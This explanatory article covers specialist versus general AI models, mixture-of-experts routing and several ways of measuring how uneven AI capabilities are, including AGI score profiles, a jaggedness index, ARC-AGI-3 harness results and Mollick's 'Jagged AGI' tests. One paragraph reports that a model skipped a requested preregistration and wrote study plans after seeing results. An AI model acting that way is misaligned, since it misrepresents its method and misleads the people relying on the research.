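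According to R&D World, the best multi-agent system scored 38.8% on PaperArena, a test of research skills, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. Dividing the work didn't bring the system close to expert level. To find out whether it helped, researchers would need to compare the system with a single agent that had the same model and computing budget.

### Why "experts" in a network aren't specialists

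Many current language models use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which some layers contain several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token. The design sounds like a team of specialists in one model, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as evidence for their view, calling it "internal specialization".

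The network's router chooses experts for each token at each layer, not once for each task. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two of them per token. That gives 28 possible pairs per layer, and a single sentence about chemistry can pass through many of them. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, which discourages it from sending all text about chemistry to one expert.

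Mistral AI found little connection between a text's subject and the experts Mixtral used to process it. The model used much the same experts for biology and philosophy papers, while certain kinds of token, such as the indentation in computer code, tended to go to particular experts. Experts in some later models, such as OLMoE, specialise more clearly in certain kinds of text, but they still share the rest of the network and are trained together with it. A developer can't take out the "medical expert", test it alone and limit its permissions, so the engineering advantages of separate systems don't apply.

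### When each design is worth it

A specialised system is most useful when its task stays the same long enough to justify the work of building it. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is such a task, because the relationship between the two doesn't change. The MedMeta result suggests that where the facts keep changing, as they do in medical guidelines, it may be better to give a general model current documents.

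The task also needs a boundary that the system can detect. GPN-Star accepts only aligned DNA, so users can't ask it unrelated questions, but a medical chatbot accepts any sentence and may answer confidently outside its field, as MYCIN did about cholera. The boundary can be hard to detect even within one field. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the types of medical image they had trained on but did poorly on rare types. A hospital could use the specialist for chest X-rays and a general model for unusual scans, if it had a reliable way to tell the two kinds of image apart.

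A specialised model that sometimes fails is much more useful when its output is cheap to check, because the developer can try it first and use the general model only when it fails. Suppose the specialist costs 0.2 cents per request and succeeds 70% of the time, a reliable check costs 0.1 cents, and the general model costs 1 cent. The average cost is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6 cents, which is 40% less than using the general model for every request. If the check costs 0.6 cents instead, the average rises to 1.1 cents, which is more than using the general model alone. Running a program's tests is usually cheap, but checking medical advice may take a doctor longer than writing it.

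Separate specialists also take up memory while they are idle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes, so five specialists of that size need 300 gigabytes. If the specialists differ only by small LoRA corrections, they can share one copy of the base model and avoid most of this extra memory use.

Whether a specialist saves money then depends on the number of requests. If it costs $6,000 a month to keep running and saves 0.8 cents per request, it needs 750,000 requests a month to break even. A bank that sorts millions of transactions a day will easily exceed that, but a small clinic with a few hundred varied questions won't. The bank must also budget for retraining, since a new general model may outperform its specialist within a year or two.

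## How even the abilities of current models are

A developer choosing between a general model and specialised ones needs to know where the general model is weak, and an overall score may not show that. Suppose testers give two assistants these scores out of 100.

| Assistant | Reasoning | Communication | Collaboration | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 59.4 | 50 |
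| B | 95 | 75 | 10 | 60 | 41.5 | 10 |

In the arithmetic mean, B's excellent reasoning makes up for its poor collaboration. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. The minimum depends only on the weakest skill.

The best summary depends on how people use the assistant. If each request needs only one of the skills, and all three kinds of request are equally common, the arithmetic mean is fair. But if every job needs all three skills, and the scores are independent chances of success, A completes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of jobs and B completes 7%.

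### Ten abilities in one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a profile of this kind to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They took ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a grader tests the system on a set of tasks for each one.

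| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. The scores also depend on the grader's judgement and on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally.

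Developers often work around a missing ability. They may put a program's entire code into the text that a model reads at once, because it can't remember the code from one day to the next, or add a search tool because its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds can create a "brittle illusion of general capability". People use notes and search engines too, so it isn't obvious that a tester should forbid them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a related ambiguity. The definition requires a system to match people across the whole profile, but it doesn't settle whether the system may rely on prompting to do so.

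Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals with averages that penalise weak abilities. For n scores s, the general formula is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

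These lower figures come from strict averages, which are good for detecting a missing ability but poor for measuring how far a system has to go. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number and reported a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With the scores in the table, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives about 15% and replacing it with 1% gives about 39%, though no memory test could distinguish a score of 0.0001% from one of 1%. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose to 30%, its geometric mean would rise to 54%, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%.

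Each of the ten scores is also a total, so it can hide gaps. GPT-5 scored 6 for hearing and speech by getting full marks for transcribing speech and two of the three points for its voice, but it got nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. It scored 7 for reasoning despite getting zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback.

### Scales that tasks and models share

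Users can't tell from a model's reasoning score whether it will manage a particular job. A method called ADeLe is meant to predict this by placing tasks and models on the same scales. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the work, which a team led by the University of Cambridge published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers rate each task's demands on 18 dimensions, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. They then work out a model's ability profile from the tasks it can and can't do.

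Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks with a reasoning demand of 2, half of those with a demand of 3 and 10% of those with a demand of 4, and the tasks demand little else. Its reasoning ability is then about 3, and it will probably fail a new task with a demand of 4. Researchers who test the model only at level 2 will disagree with those who test it only at level 4 about whether it can reason. The team found that contradictory claims about AI reasoning came from such differences in test difficulty. It also found that benchmarks often test abilities other than the ones their designers intended.

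According to the school, the profiles accurately predict success and failure on unfamiliar tasks. Two of the study's authors work there, so independent tests would be useful. The method also suits some skills better than others. An algebra problem requires the same reasoning whoever sets it, but the difficulty of a negotiation depends on the other party, who may change position halfway through.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on expert judgement. Its specialists defined five levels on each of nine scales, with level 5 comparable to human ability. They put the most advanced language models at about level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. They based most ratings on models from the GPT-4 period, so the ratings are a poor guide to current systems.

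Systems with the same rating can also have very different abilities. Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at level 2 for social interaction, but its strengths are almost the opposite of ChatGPT's. It has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Because the scale counts embodiment, a text-only assistant would have trouble reaching the top level, however well it responded to people.

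### A number for jaggedness

None of these methods directly measures how uneven a system is compared with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do so. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, first express a model's score x on each task as a distance from the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ. They limit this distance to a maximum, C, in either direction, so that one extraordinary score can't dominate the result:

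$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these values across N tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

An index of zero means the model is equally far above or below people at everything. A uniformly bad model can therefore score zero, so the index is useful only alongside the average.

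To illustrate the method, Morris and colleagues applied it to two tasks, the AIME mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model appears both better and more even, but it appears more even partly because the mathematics test leaves it little room to score higher. Human contestants average 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above average. A perfect score on the puzzles is 1.57 above. Any model that gets everything right on both tests will have an index of about 0.47, however far its mathematical ability exceeds what the contest can measure.

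The limit C can hide a widening gap in the same way. If one model is 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 below them in vision, its index is 2. If its successor is 8 above in mathematics and equal to people in vision, the gap has doubled. With C = 3, however, the mathematics score still counts as 3, and the index falls to 1.5. A falling index is therefore good evidence that abilities are becoming more even only if the tests can still measure improvement and few scores reach the limit.

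### What a common factor does and doesn't show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which seems hard to reconcile with jaggedness. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac applied it to hundreds of language models and found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one shared by tests of knowledge and of reading and writing. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, which covered far fewer models, found three separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

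Differences in developers' resources can explain the general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many capabilities were highly correlated with the amount of computing used in pretraining. A developer that can afford more computing can usually also afford better data for mathematics, conversation and everything else, so the scores would rise together even if the skills were largely unrelated inside the network.

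The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that model m has a single capability C, and that benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch then finds the values that best fit the published scores, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. For example, Epoch puts the original GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The last two are too close to rank, because their margins of error overlap almost completely. The index can't be evidence that a single capability exists, because the formula assumes one. That evidence has to come from how well the formula predicts scores that Epoch left out of the fit.

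Some differences between models remain once researchers remove the general factor. Epoch researchers reported in 2025 that the largest remaining difference separated models that were good at tasks requiring many actions, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, from models with the reverse pattern. Claude models were typical of the first group. Individual models also score unevenly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on its overall index and gave it the highest accuracy it had recorded on a test of knowledge, but the model did worse than its leading rivals on hallucination, which means giving false answers with confidence.

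Models' abilities could be severely uneven even with a perfect general factor. In the invented example below, each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the human average.

| Model | Mathematics | Collaboration | Gap | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | −3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Medium | +1 | −2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Large | +2 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The models' scores in mathematics and collaboration are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet by human standards, every model is much better at mathematics than at collaboration. Factor analysis does not show this gap because it subtracts the average score on each task before comparing the models, which removes any weakness they all share.

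A common factor counts against the idea that a language model is just a bundle of unrelated tricks. It also helps buyers, since the model that is better overall will usually be better at a task they haven't tested. But it mostly describes which models are better, so a buyer who needs to know whether the best model is good enough at a particular task still has to test it on that task.

### One model, two scores

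ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, requires a system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as isolating abstract reasoning in situations that require planning and adaptation. People can solve all the games, but the best score among leading models was only about 0.5% when the test came out.

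In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a model information about the game and carries out its moves. The second harness let the model use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the text available to it at any moment. These features may have helped the model retain what it had learned, since a game can produce far more information than a model can keep track of.

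The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with good supporting software. The 37-point difference means that part of the weakness on the standard harness came from how the model and its software worked together. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the second harness a workaround for poor memory. Morris and colleagues recommend measuring jaggedness both for the model alone and for the whole system, and Astra's two scores show how much the results can differ.

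Both scores are far above the best result from six months earlier, so a striking example of a task that people find easy and models can't do has largely disappeared. However, these are still games, with clear rules and an end that a program can detect.

### "Jagged AGI" in November 2026

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, and several co-authors introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe AI's uneven abilities. In November 2026, he tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He defined AGI there as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He concluded that the model "almost" met this definition and called it "Jagged AGI".

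The model turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console on its first attempt, without public instructions. It also produced a business plan after screening 22 ideas and reading the agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick thought the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

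Its failures were mostly of judgement. When Mollick asked for an enjoyable online version of a famously hard literature course, it built an accurate but joyless one. After he complained, it produced a childish game in which visitors rang bells. Its economics paper grew to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't properly preregister the study as he had asked, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. In the literature project, it fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it noticed none of them itself.

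These are one experienced user's impressions of tasks he chose, and no human experts did the same work for comparison. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't test it because he couldn't afford to use the model for more than a few minutes at a time.

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Mollick's label for the models stayed the same, but his examples of their weaknesses became much more advanced. In an April 2025 article quoted by Willison (2025), he described o3 and Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but unreliable in others. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* later gave fairly simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine as examples of weakness. By November 2026, he thought that simple errors and hallucinations were no longer the main problem.

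Simple failures may not have gone away. *The bias still making some experts underestimate LLMs*, a 2026 forum post, claims that even Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can fail one task while doing extremely well on an almost identical one. The car-wash experiments, which used slightly older models, make this plausible. A profile that averaged the two tasks would not reveal such failures.

### Why strong models have had uneven effects

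Models this capable have still had only a modest effect on most professions. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes this to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a training environment and the real world. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because a floor stays still and is easy to simulate. Hammering is harder to learn this way because a slight error in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can teach the robot a grip that fails in reality.

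Lee thinks programming and mathematics are like walking, because a program follows the same precise rules in training and in use, and a computer can check a formal proof in either setting. He thinks most office work is more like hammering, because it involves other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. He therefore doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

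This adds to the argument that models improve fastest where a program can check their answers. A program can easily check whether a customer signed a contract, but a sales model also has to practise on customers who behave like real ones. Training CollabLLM poses the same difficulty because it relies on a simulated user.

Lee's explanation fits the strong progress in mathematics and code, but it isn't the only one. Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could already transform large parts of the economy, and that human institutions are slow to keep up. He thinks the models can reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. If institutions are the main obstacle, firms that reorganise their work around current models should see large gains in many professions. If Lee is right, even those firms will find that the gains shrink wherever the work depends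 on how other people respond.

Both explanations could be partly true, and the amount of guidance matters to each. A model may save an expert months of work even if it needs the expert to notice when a website it built is dull or a paper it wrote is too long. But it can't yet replace the expert's judgement, and someone without that expertise may not notice the problem.

### The skills that are hardest to see

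Researchers measure models' mathematics and coding much better than their communication, and their communication somewhat better than their collaboration. They can check mathematical answers automatically and compare models' results with those from human contests, whereas the judges who score tone or emotional support often disagree. The OECD counts thousands of language tests, but relatively few that cover social interaction in its full complexity.

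The chess experiments showed that a good score with one partner may not carry over to another, so a fair test of collaboration needs many partners, preferably real people. Such tests are slow and expensive, and their results can go out of date when the next model is released.

The broad assessments mostly don't measure collaboration. The ten-part definition of AGI has no separate score for it, but gives 2 points out of 100 for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. GPT-5 received both points, along with full marks for writing, but neither result shows whether the model would ask a colleague the right question at the right time. Mollick's definition explicitly excludes interacting with other people, so a system could meet it fully and still be a poor colleague.

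Current models' abilities are probably more even than they used to be on tasks that a program can score, because models have improved greatly at puzzles and games that used to expose their weaknesses. The remaining weaknesses now seem to be more in judgement, long projects and work with other people, although the evidence for this comes more from expert users than from controlled tests. These weaknesses are also harder to notice. An expert can spot a wrong answer to a visual puzzle in seconds, but has to read much of a 182-page paper to discover that most of it should be cut.

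Nobody can yet tell whether total unevenness has fallen. Morris and colleagues left measuring real models on a broad set of tasks to future research, and the result will depend heavily on which skills the set includes. Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 covers only mathematics and visual puzzles. If testers added collaboration, the index would rise to 1.76 if the model scored 2 standard deviations below people, or fall to 0.74 if it scored 1.4 above.
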